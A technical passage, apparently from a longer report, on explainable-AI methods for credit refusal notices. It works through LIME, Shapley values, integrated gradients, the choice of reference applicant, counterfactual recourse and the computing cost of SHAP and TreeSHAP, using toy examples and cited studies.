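The original LIME method fits a linear formula to probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that log odds suit a linear formula better, since both can take any value, but that the coefficients then no longer measure changes in probability. LIME sorts numeric inputs into bins by default, according to *FAT Forensics* (2019), so it may treat utilization of 81 percent and 99 percent as the same. *FAT Forensics* also tried replacing the linear formula with a small decision tree, which explained the same prediction with conditions such as thresholds instead of weights.

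### Shapley values by hand

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide what a group earns among its members. In a credit model, the members are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and a starting score. The method adds the applicant's inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the score, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

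The formula for input i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) - v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes i. The value v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose the toy lender compares the refused applicant, at 0.4, with a reference applicant who has no adverse marks, at -3.0. The gap is 3.4. Starting from the reference applicant and adding one mark at a time gives:

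| Order of adding the marks | Late payment | Utilization | Young file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization, late payment, young file | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Utilization, young file, late payment | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Young file, utilization, late payment | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Late payment, utilization, young file | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Late payment, young file, utilization | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Young file, late payment, utilization | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
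| **Average** | **1.6** | **1.3** | **0.5** |

Whichever of utilization and the late payment comes later in an order gets the whole 0.8. Each comes later in three of the six orders, so each gets half of the 0.8 on average.

Shapley values are popular largely because they are the only attributions with all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get equal attributions.
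- Dummy: an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

These properties leave no other way to divide the 0.8. Additivity lets us treat the term 0.8UL as a separate model. Utilization and the late payment are interchangeable in that model, so symmetry gives each of them 0.4.

Additivity is the hardest of the four to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites game theorists who described it as "mathematically convenient". Kumar and colleagues accept that it produces sensible results when the model is a sum. But if a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the result. With values of 10 and 0.1, for example, the product is 1 and each input gets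 0.5.

The result also depends on which output the method explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, showed that the most important input, and even the signs, can differ between the probability, the log odds and the decision from one model. In the toy case the late payment always comes first, but the other two change:

| Output explained | Gap | Late payment | Utilization | Young file |
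|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability of default | 55 points | 26 points | 22 points | 7 points |
| Refusal (1) or approval (0) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The short credit history counts as much as credit utilization toward the refusal itself, because either one, combined with the late payment, is enough for the lender to refuse.

### What it means to remove an input

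The formula requires a score for an applicant about whom only some inputs are known, but the model was built to score complete records. The method has to fill in the rest, and there are three common ways to do it:

- Conditional distribution: average the model's scores over records that match the applicant on the known inputs.
- Independent draws: keep the known inputs and take the others from randomly chosen records, whether or not the combination makes sense.
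- Fixed reference: take the missing values from one chosen record, as in the calculation above.

These agree when the inputs are unrelated and the model is linear, provided that the reference is the average record. They can differ widely when inputs are correlated. Suppose a simpler model adds 1.2 to the log odds for a late payment in the past year and uses nothing else. The lender's files also record whether the applicant paid late in the past two years. Of all applicants, 20 percent paid late in the past year and so have both marks, 10 percent have only the two-year mark, and 70 percent have neither. An applicant with both marks gets these attributions:

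| Way of filling in | Late in past year | Late in past two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Independent draws | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Fixed reference with no marks | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

The conditional version credits the two-year mark although the model never uses it. When nothing is known about an applicant, the average contribution to the score is 20 percent of 1.2, or 0.24. Two-thirds of the people with the two-year mark also paid late in the past year, so learning of that mark raises the average to 0.80, an increase of 0.56. If the one-year mark is already known, the two-year mark adds nothing. The credit given to the two-year mark is the average of 0.56 and 0, or 0.28.

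The conditional version can make a discriminatory model look less discriminatory. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) describe a hiring model that recommends every man and no women. In their data, only men were good at lifting. For a man who was good at lifting, the conditional version gave sex and lifting ability equal credit for the recommendation, while independent draws gave all the credit to sex.

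Independent draws and a fixed reference give zero attribution to inputs the model doesn't use, but they can make the model score applicants who could not exist. In the example, 70 percent of the draws for the two-year mark would create someone who paid late in the past year but not in the past two. This does no harm when the model doesn't use that mark. If boosted trees used both marks, the attribution would depend partly on scores for applicants of a kind absent from the training data. Sudjianto and Burakov point out the same problem with balance, credit limit and utilization, which is the balance divided by the limit. They treat the three as a block, so the method replaces them together.

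The conditional version avoids impossible applicants but is hard to compute from real records. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) considers an applicant whose value for every input is unique in the data. Once any one of those values is fixed, the only matching record is the applicant's own, so whichever input comes first gets the whole gap. Averaging over all orders then gives every input the same attribution, regardless of how the model uses it. Including records that nearly match avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be.

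Redundant inputs cause a further problem for the conditional version. Kumar and colleagues showed that when a lender includes an exact copy of one input in the explanation, the other inputs' attributions can change too, even though every applicant's score stays the same.

Users of standard software may not know which version of Shapley values they are getting. The original paper on SHAP, the best-known tool, defined the attributions with conditional averages. According to Kumar and colleagues, however, SHAP's general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, uses independent draws, while one version of its algorithm for trees estimates conditional averages from the training records that reached each branch. SHAP also uses a sample of background records, so repeated runs with different samples can give different attributions, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes. *Local Additive Feature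 Attribution* (2026) endorses earlier advice to name the version when publishing Shapley values.

### Which version suits which purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right way to fill in an input depends on what someone wants to learn. A refused applicant wants to know about the lender's model, so the attribution should credit only the inputs that model uses, which independent draws ensure.

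They tested the idea with a logistic regression on Lending Club loans. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the ranking from independent draws than with the ranking from the conditional version. But the test's design favored independent draws, because in a logistic regression that version's attribution is the coefficient multiplied by the input's distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when someone resets the input. The match would be less close for boosted trees with interactions.

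The conditional version suits someone who is using the model to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a cancer drug using 40 of 1,000 genes, then tried to identify the 40. They found more of them with conditional attributions, because these spread credit among genes that vary together instead of concentrating it on the few that the model used.

In lending, a validator could use the conditional version to look for proxies. If a model excludes a protected characteristic but the characteristic still gets a large attribution, other inputs may be acting as proxies for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler checks, such as measuring correlations, can find proxies too.

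A fixed reference suits a specific comparison, such as why this applicant scored worse than someone the lender approved. Sundararajan and Najmi add that the reference can share the applicant's age or anything else the applicant cannot change, so that those inputs receive zero attribution and the others explain the gap. A lender writing refusal notices has to choose its reference applicants carefully, because a poor choice can mislead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against setting every input to zero, because what zero means can be arbitrary. In a credit file, such a record might describe someone with no income and no accounts.

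### Integrated gradients for neural networks

A neural network's score usually changes smoothly with its inputs, which allows another kind of attribution. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference record x' to the applicant's record x and adds up the slope of the score along the way:

IGi = (xi - x'i) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi dα, for α from 0 to 1, with the slope taken at x' + α(x - x')

If the toy score accepted fractional inputs, its slope for utilization would be 0.9 + 0.8L. Along the line from no marks to all three, L rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so utilization gets 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.3. The late payment gets 1.6 and the young file gets 0.5. All three values are the same as the Shapley values.

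The two methods can disagree when interactions are more complicated. Sundararajan and Najmi use a model that cubes the sum of two inputs as an example. For inputs of 5 and 1 and a reference of zero, integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own set of properties.

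Integrated gradients does not work for boosted trees because their scores change in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The method also follows a straight line between two records, which can pass through impossible applicants, such as someone with half a late payment.

### The dispute over what Shapley values mean

Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley values do not answer a clear question. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. When a method compares an applicant's score with the average score, that average may not match any real applicant.

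Merrick and Taly had already proposed a way around this problem. They showed that attributions from independent draws are averages of many separate calculations, each comparing the applicant with one reference record. A lender can therefore choose references that suit its question and interpret the result as explaining why the applicant's score differs from theirs. Kumar and colleagues recognized this interpretation but objected that each attribution still averages over the different orders in which inputs can be changed, so it does not describe the effect of any particular change.

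The toy refusal supports their point. The Shapley value for utilization is 1.3, but paying down the card would lower the applicant's log odds by 1.7, because it would also remove the interaction with the late payment. The 1.3 is the average of that 1.7 and the 0.9 that high utilization would add for someone with no late payment. The attribution also does not show that the applicant would still be refused after paying down the card.

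Even the sign of an attribution can be a poor guide to action. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that subtracts the square of an input from the score, applied to someone whose input is 4. If other people's values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the Shapley value is -3, but if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, it is +12. The sign changes because this person's square, 16, is above the average square in the first case (13) and below it in the second (28). Raising the input lowers the score in both cases, so someone who took the +12 as advice to raise it would end up with a lower score.

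Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a more radical criticism in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They look for the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee a decision whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. For the refused applicant, the late payment combined with either of the other marks guarantees a refusal, so all three inputs are relevant.

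Even at the toy lender, a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero while irrelevant inputs have nonzero values. The lender narrowly approves, at -1.6, the applicant with high utilization and a young file but no late payment. The absence of a late payment guarantees approval by itself, so payment history is the only relevant input. But when the applicant is compared with the reference applicant, who has no marks, the Shapley values are 0.9 for utilization, 0.5 for the young file and zero for payment history.

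A defender could reply that these numbers correctly explain why this applicant looks riskier than the reference. Payment history cannot explain that difference because neither the applicant nor the reference has paid late. On this view, the numbers would mislead only someone who wanted to know why the lender approved the application.

Huang and Marques-Silva average over every combination of inputs, as if all were equally likely, rather than relying on a single reference. They prove that misleading cases exist for models with any number of inputs above a small minimum. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The output is 1 whenever input A is 1. When A is 0, the output is 1.5 if input B is 1 and -0.5 if B is 0. When both inputs are 1, A alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley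 value is zero and B's is 0.25.

A's score of zero comes from averaging. If A comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and if it comes second, it lowers it from 1.25 to 1. When the calculation is split by reference, as Merrick and Taly suggest, A gets 0.5 against one possible reference, -0.5 against another and zero against the other two. Reporting these scores separately would show that A matters. But against the reference where both inputs are 0, B still gets 1.0, twice as much as A, so choosing a better reference does not fully answer the criticism.

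In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) measured how often an irrelevant input gets a larger Shapley value, ignoring sign, than a relevant one. This happened in 19.7 percent of possible cases for a published medical decision tree and 16.8 percent for a textbook tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. For models built from five public datasets, the figure ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 percent. These rates may not carry over to lending, where some combinations of inputs are far more common than others.

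They also answered the objection that relevance and attribution measure different things. They argued that no reasonable definition of importance could give zero to an input that decides the outcome and the largest value to one that is irrelevant to it. They added that their first experiments with fixed references had found even more problems.

The critics have since narrowed their claim. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problems to v(S), the rule for scoring a partly known applicant. Létoffé and colleagues now use Shapley's formula with a different rule. A simple rule of this kind sets v(S) to 1 if the known inputs guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. In their example, it gives A all the credit. For the toy refusal, it gives 0.67 to the late payment and 0.17 to each of the other marks, the same split as when the decision is explained against the reference with no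 marks. For the narrowly approved applicant, it gives payment history all the credit. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* concludes that its proposed rules are at least as hard to compute as the earlier ones, which could limit their use on models with hundreds of inputs.

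## Turning attributions into reasons for a refusal

A refusal notice usually lists up to four short reasons, while an attribution may contain hundreds of numbers, several of them about the same thing. To turn the attribution into reasons, a lender has to decide whom to compare the applicant with, which inputs to group and what to call them. Changing the comparison can change the main reason on the notice, even for the same applicant and model.

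### A bank's procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a procedure that works with any credit model. They worked at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The steps are:

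1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Subtract the reference applicant's log odds of default from the refused applicant's. The reasons have to account for this gap.
3. Combine inputs that measure nearly the same thing into groups.
4. Divide the gap among the groups using baseline Shapley values. This is the fixed-reference version, in which a group keeps the reference applicant's values until its turn comes.
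5. Rank the groups by how much they raised the estimated risk, and put the top few into words.

Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. Their model was a neural network with monotone constraints and ten inputs, and the imaginary lender refused anyone with a default probability above 25 percent. One refused applicant had a probability of 86 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for the reference applicant, a gap of 5.91 in log odds:

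| Group | Inputs attributed separately | Attributed as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.85, 0.98 and 1.71 | 4.48 |
| Age of credit file | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Balances | 0.03 and -0.20 | -0.33 |
| Utilization | 0.00 and -0.02 | -0.02 |
| Credit inquiries | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Grouping gives the applicant two distinct reasons, whereas without it three of the top four would have been about late payments. The three separate values for late payments add up to 4.55, slightly more than the group's 4.48, because the attribution divides interactions differently when inputs move together. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore warn that a lender can't generally get group results by adding up the values that standard software produces for each input.

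Grouping balance, limit and utilization also keeps the three consistent with each other. Odd combinations can still arise between groups, such as one person's late payments paired with another person's very new credit file.

A lender that groups features still has to choose the wording of the reason. A large contribution from the group containing balance, limit and utilization could mean that the balance is too high, the limit too low or the utilization too high. The lender has to compare the applicant's values with those of the reference applicants to see which applies.

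### The choice of reference applicant

The toy lender approves five kinds of applicant, and any of them could serve as the reference. The refused applicant, who has all three marks, gets a different set of contributions from each:

| Reference applicant's marks | Gap | Late payment | Utilization | Young file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Young file | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0 |
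| High utilization | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Late payment | 2.2 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| High utilization, young file | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The late payment is the leading reason in every row except the fourth, where the reference applicant also paid late. In that row the late payment contributes nothing, and utilization leads with 1.7. Each row correctly explains why the refused applicant scored worse than that row's reference applicant.

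Even if the lender averages over several references, the top reason depends on the mix. If it weights all five kinds of applicant equally, the late payment ranks above utilization, 1.44 to 0.86. If it uses only the two kinds closest to the cutoff, and twice as many of those applicants have a late payment as have the other two marks, utilization ranks above the late payment, 1.13 to 0.67.

According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly choose a reference with the best or nearly the best value on every input. They suggest that percentiles such as the median would be more reasonable. In their example they set each input to its 75th percentile, which still produced a very safe applicant. One person in the example was refused with a default probability of 29 percent. In log odds, that was only 0.22 above the cutoff but 3.24 above the reference. About 93 percent of the gap that the reasons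 explained was therefore the difference between a very safe applicant and one who would barely pass.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the cutoff, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. One of the two methods in the CFPB's official comments also compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark, while the other uses everyone who applied. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that both methods pick out an applicant's most extreme weaknesses rather than near misses. They see some justification for this, since applicants may want to know what counted most against them.

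Nair and colleagues also considered using the approvable record closest to each refused applicant's own as the reference. They were concerned that the boundary between approval and refusal is itself an estimate, and that a lender could struggle to explain to customers why each had a different reference.

### The same reversal in simulated credit files

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of reference applicants changes the leading reason for a refusal. They simulated credit bureau files with six groups of inputs, trained boosted trees on them and refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. They then explained each refusal twice, each time comparing the refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. For the first explanation they chose the 50 at random. For the second they chose those most similar to the refused applicant, meaning those who most often ended up on the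 same branches of the model's trees.

The leading group changed for 32 percent of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7 percent, and switching to another boosted-tree program changed it for 3 to 6 percent. A lender could therefore work hard on its model's accuracy and still have the main reason on many notices depend on a choice it had barely considered.

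Their most detailed case is a refused applicant who was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit and had an account at least 90 days past due:

| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| References with a late payment | 54% | 100% |
| References' average utilization | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card debt and limits | -0.07 | 1.14 |
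| Contribution of file age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, all groups | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the reversal was unusually large, but it also shows a problem with wording. With the random references, the second reason would be file age, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulated risk formula treats young files as safer when utilization is high, so a long history counted against the applicant. A notice that listed "length of credit history" would be accurate, but almost any reader would think the history was too short.

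They describe the choice between the two sets of references as a policy question that the Shapley formula can't settle. Similar references allow a comparison between people in similar circumstances, but the explanation then leaves out whatever those people share, which may be decisive. In the toy case, comparing the applicant with another late payer leaves out the late payment, even though the lender would have approved the same application without it. A lender should fix its rule for choosing references in advance, because otherwise it could pick the comparison that gives the most convenient reasons.

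### Scorecards, additive models and boosted trees

A scorecard simplifies the calculation but also needs a reference. On the toy scorecard, which omits the interaction, the refused applicant loses 35 points for the late payment, 26 for utilization and 14 for the young file, relative to someone with none of these marks. If 60 percent of the approved applicants used for comparison have a late payment, 10 percent have high utilization and 40 percent have a young file, their average losses are 21, 2.6 and 5.6 points. The refused applicant is then about 14 points below average on payment history, 23 on utilization and 8 on file age, so utilization replaces the late payment as the leading reason.

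In an additive model without pairs, an input's contribution is the difference between two heights on its curve, one for the applicant and one for the reference. The lender never has to score an invented applicant, and a group's contribution is simply the sum of its members' contributions. Interactions complicate this slightly. For a term b × x1 × x2, Nair and colleagues give input 1 a share of

b × (x1 - r1) × (x2 + r2)/2

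where r1 and r2 are the reference applicant's values. In the toy score, utilization therefore contributes 0.9 + 0.8 × (1 + 0)/2 = 1.3 against someone with no marks, and 0.9 + 0.8 × (1 + 1)/2 = 1.7 against someone who paid late. A validator can check such a figure with a pencil.

With boosted trees, the lender has to mix the two applicants' records and run each mixture through the model. Six groups give 64 mixtures for each reference. The result is as exact as for the additive model, but a validator has to rerun the model to confirm it.

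Nair and colleagues also object to trees, and to scorecards with bins, because their scores change in jumps. If two applicants fall on opposite sides of a jump, the difference between their scores stays the same however similar their files are. Nair and colleagues concede that the jumps may be small in a model with many trees. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because any lender with a fixed cutoff will sometimes approve one of two nearly identical applicants and refuse the other, however smooth the score.

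### Conditional weight of evidence

Unlike the weight of evidence on a traditional scorecard, Sudjianto and Burakov's conditional version measures how much one characteristic adds once the rest of the file is known:

conditional WoE = log odds of default given the whole file - log odds given the file without that characteristic

For example, suppose applicants who match this one on everything except card debt and limits default 10 percent of the time. If this applicant's card information raises the estimate to 20 percent, the odds of default rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. The conditional weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81. To estimate it, a second model is trained to predict the first model's probabilities without the card information, and its log odds are subtracted from the first model's.

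This measure doesn't use a reference applicant, so it avoids the reversal described above. For the applicant in the table, it is 2.01 for late payments and 1.05 for card debt and limits. A credit analyst can conclude that both are bad signs in this file.

However, Sudjianto and Burakov say that conditional weight of evidence is not a reason for a refusal. It measures information about default, whereas a notice has to explain a score. Suppose that 80 percent of the toy lender's applicants with a late payment and a young file also have high utilization. Someone who knew only about the first two marks would estimate the refused applicant's risk at about 52 percent. Learning of the high utilization raises this to 60 percent, so its conditional weight of evidence is only 0.31. If half of those applicants had high utilization, the figure would be 0.78. The model would give the applicant the same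 score in both cases, and utilization would affect that score in the same way.

The values also don't add up to the total evidence. If a lender records the same late payment twice, each record adds nothing once the other is known, so both get zero, although the late payment may have caused the refusal. Among refused applicants in the simulation, the values summed to about 0.8 on average, while the evidence in the whole file was about 1.5.

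### What would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give an example of a counterfactual explanation: an applicant who earned £30,000 would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. They find such a statement by searching for a record x' that minimizes

λ × (f(x') - y')² + d(x, x')

Here x is the applicant's actual record, f(x') is the model's score for the altered record x', and y' is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalizes missing the target score, and the second penalizes large changes to the actual record. The search increases λ until the altered record's score is close enough to y'.

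The distance d has to combine income, years and numbers of accounts. Wachter and colleagues divide the absolute change in each input by its median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the median, and add up the results. If incomes typically differ from the median by £10,000 and file ages by three years, a £10,000 raise counts as much as three more years of history. This sum tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs, which makes them easier to explain.

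Wachter and colleagues used an optimizer that follows the slope of the score, which fails on boosted trees. For those models, researchers have used integer programming or a smooth approximation of the trees. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) describes looking up a real approved applicant and accounting exactly for the difference in score. A real applicant's combination of features is known to be possible, although an optimizer may find a smaller change.

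The toy lender has few enough applicants to check every change:

| Change to the refused application | f | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Older file | -0.1 | Refuse |
| Lower utilization | -1.3 | Refuse |
| No late payment | -1.6 | Approve |
| Lower utilization and older file | -1.8 | Approve |

A search for the smallest change would select removing the late payment, since that alters only one input. But the applicant can't undo a late payment and has to wait until it no longer counts as recent. The only change the applicant could make this month is paying down the card, which isn't enough for approval.

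A useful search therefore needs constraints on which changes are possible. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) list typical ones for lending in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. Applicants can't change their age at will, the number of late payments must be a whole number, and an applicant who gains three years of credit history must also get three years older.

Other links between inputs are harder to write down. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who is assessed on income and length of employment. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets length of employment, so the applicant might reach the income recommended in the explanation and still be refused. An applicant who waits for a raise improves both, and may need a smaller raise than the one recommended.

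Effort is also hard to measure from the lender's data. In another of their examples, an applicant could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for six more months. If the raise would take six months of grueling work, waiting is better, but someone who needs credit now and could change jobs at once might prefer to earn more. The lender usually doesn't know which situation an applicant is in. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals, which leaves the choice to the applicant.

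### When a true reason is bad advice

The leading reason on a notice may be accurate and still not help the applicant. If the toy lender compares the refused applicant with another late payer, it will list utilization first, but paying down the card alone would lead to a second refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows that advice can work exactly when the changes affect every set of facts that would be enough for a refusal by itself. The toy applicant has two such sets, each made up of the late payment and one of the other marks. Removing the late payment affects both sets, while paying down the card affects only one.

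Relying on attributions can also leave the most useful reason out of a notice. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log odds when they occur together but nothing separately. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent inquiries. But correcting the utilization alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilization wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

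Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone would solve that case but fail in others. If a model adds a penalty when either of two inputs is bad, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either input.

Cheon and colleagues measured how often the usual reasons for a refusal would help applicants get approved. For each refused applicant in FICO's home-equity data, they listed the four inputs with the largest SHAP values and checked whether any allowed change to one of those inputs alone would lead to approval. For logistic regression, 77.3 percent of the lists contained no such input, and for boosted trees, 82.3 percent. With LIME, the figures were about 93 percent for both models.

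Those percentages make the methods look worse than they are, because many applicants had no single change available:

| Refused applicants who could get approval by | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one input | 41.0% | 25.3% |
| Changing two or more inputs | 36.8% | 21.6% |
| No allowed change | 22.2% | 53.1% |

The SHAP lists included at least one helpful input for 22.7 percent of applicants refused by the logistic regression, or 55 percent of those whom a single change could have helped. For boosted trees, the second share was about 70 percent. SHAP often listed no helpful input when one existed, but the larger obstacle was that most refused applicants couldn't qualify by changing only one input.

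Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by responsiveness, the share of allowed changes to an input that would lead to approval. Suppose an applicant has three loans and no guarantor, and the model would approve the application with two loans or none but not with one. The number of loans then has a responsiveness of two-thirds. If adding a guarantor always leads to approval, that input scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

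A US lender could not replace its reasons for refusal with this ranking. Regulation B requires it to give every principal reason, including those the applicant cannot change. The ranking would also have given most applicants in the home-equity data an empty list. Barocas and colleagues point out that principal reasons justify a decision, while counterfactuals help someone get a different one. A lender can do both by listing the principal reasons and adding separate advice that it has tested on the model.

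Testing matters because it isn't always obvious which direction of change would lead to approval. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with 99 percent utilization whom their boosted trees would have approved at 66 percent but not at 55 percent. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, would have been approved only by earning at least $581 less. Monotone constraints on utilization and income would rule out both results. The first applicant would still need to know how far to pay down the balance, which a US notice doesn't have to include.

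## The cost of producing explanations at scale

Explaining every refusal takes computing time to produce the attributions and staff time to review them. For boosted trees, the computing probably costs well under a cent per applicant. Most of the expense is in validating the procedure and reading its results.

### Counting the evaluations

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's score for every subset of the inputs. With 30 inputs there are 2^30 subsets, or about a billion. Suppose the model takes 50 microseconds to score one record, which is plausible for a boosted model with more than a thousand trees. Explaining one refusal against one reference applicant would take almost 15 hours.

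Grouping the inputs, which lenders may do anyway to get distinct reasons, makes the calculation manageable, because six groups have only 64 subsets. A lender that explained a million applications a day, each against 100 reference applicants, would need 6.4 billion evaluations a day, or about 74,000 a second. At 50 microseconds each, that would take about four processor cores. If the lender explained only its refusals, and refused one application in five, one core would be enough.

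Each additional group doubles the computation. Explaining all one million applications would take about 240 cores with 12 groups and about 60,000 with 20. A lender that wants a separate attribution for each of several hundred inputs therefore needs a method that avoids scoring every subset.

### Sampling some of the subsets

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP software, scores only a sample of the subsets. It works because Shapley values are also the solution to a regression, as Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, explain. The regression gives each input a number and predicts a subset's effect on the score by adding up the numbers of its members. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimize the weighted squared error, provided that they add up to the whole gap between the applicant and the reference. A subset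 with s of the n inputs has the weight

w(s) = 1 / [C(n, s) × s × (n - s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. KernelSHAP draws subsets with probabilities proportional to these weights, scores them and solves the regression on the sample. With 30 inputs, it draws subsets of one input about eight times as often as subsets of 15.

The standard software also scores the complement of each subset it draws, which contains all the inputs left out. The toy score shows why this helps. Adding only high utilization to the reference applicant, who has no marks, raises the log odds by 0.9. The other two marks account for 1.7 of the total gap of 3.4, so adding utilization last raises the log odds by the remaining 1.7. The average of 0.9 and 1.7 is 1.3, the exact Shapley value. A single pair of subsets would not be enough if three or more inputs interacted together.

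Musco and Witter roughly halved the average error by changing how the method draws subsets. Their version, Leverage SHAP, picks a subset size at random, with every size equally likely, then a random subset of that size. In one comparison on eight datasets, they used only five evaluations per input, or 150 for a model with 30 inputs.

They also proved that the number of evaluations needed for a good fit grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. However, their guarantee covers the regression's overall fit, so the top four inputs may still come out in the wrong order. If the fourth and fifth attributions are 0.31 and 0.29, an error of 0.03 could put the wrong reason on the notice. A lender can check for this by repeating the calculation with a different random seed, and can enlarge the sample if the reasons change.

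### How TreeSHAP avoids the subsets

Boosted trees allow an exact shortcut. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) begins with a direct method whose work grows with T × L × 2^n, for T trees with L leaves each and n inputs. It then presents TreeSHAP, which replaces 2^n with the square of the trees' depth, D²:

1. The program treats each leaf separately and adds up the results, as the additivity property allows.
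2. For each leaf, it considers only the inputs on the path that leads there. A leaf at the end of seven questions involves at most seven inputs, however many the model uses.
3. It doesn't list the subsets of those inputs. A subset's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so the program keeps one running total for each size and updates the totals as it moves down the path.
4. At the leaf, it removes each input from the totals in turn to find that input's contribution.

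If the path to a leaf has up to D questions, removing one input takes about D steps and each leaf can have D inputs to remove, so each leaf takes up to about D² steps. FinRegLab's boosted-tree model had 1,414 trees, each up to seven questions deep and so with at most 128 leaves. Multiplying the number of trees by the leaves per tree and by D² gives up to 8.9 million steps to explain one applicant's score, compared with about 9,900 questions to calculate it. By this rough count, an explanation takes several hundred times as much computation as a score, though it probably still takes only milliseconds.

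Even if each explanation takes milliseconds, explaining a very large dataset can take hours. *Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) reports that explaining 20 million records at LinkedIn took as long as 15 hours on 100 processor cores, for a model with 400 trees of depth 12. Yang made two improvements. The first skips subsets that contribute nothing because the record fails a condition on the path, which made the program about 1.5 times as fast. The second calculates the totals in advance, since they depend only on the trees, which made it about 2.5 times as fast. Preparing the totals saves time overall only after about 22 records for trees of depth 6 and 2,300 for trees of depth 14, and the lender has to prepare them again whenever it changes the model.

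These speeds are for TreeSHAP's path-dependent version, which fills in a missing input by using the share of training records that went down each branch. It has no reference applicants, so it cannot compare a refused applicant with people the lender approved. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) points out that it can also give different explanations for two trees that always make the same predictions. Retraining could therefore change the reasons on a notice without changing any applicant's score.

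### Adding reference applicants

TreeSHAP also has a version with reference applicants. In the standard SHAP package, it compares every applicant with every reference, so its work grows with the number of applicants multiplied by the number of references. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, timed several methods on a public fraud dataset. They explained 472,432 payments against 118,108 reference records, using a model with 100 trees of depth 6:

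| Method | Work grows with | Time |
|---|---|---|
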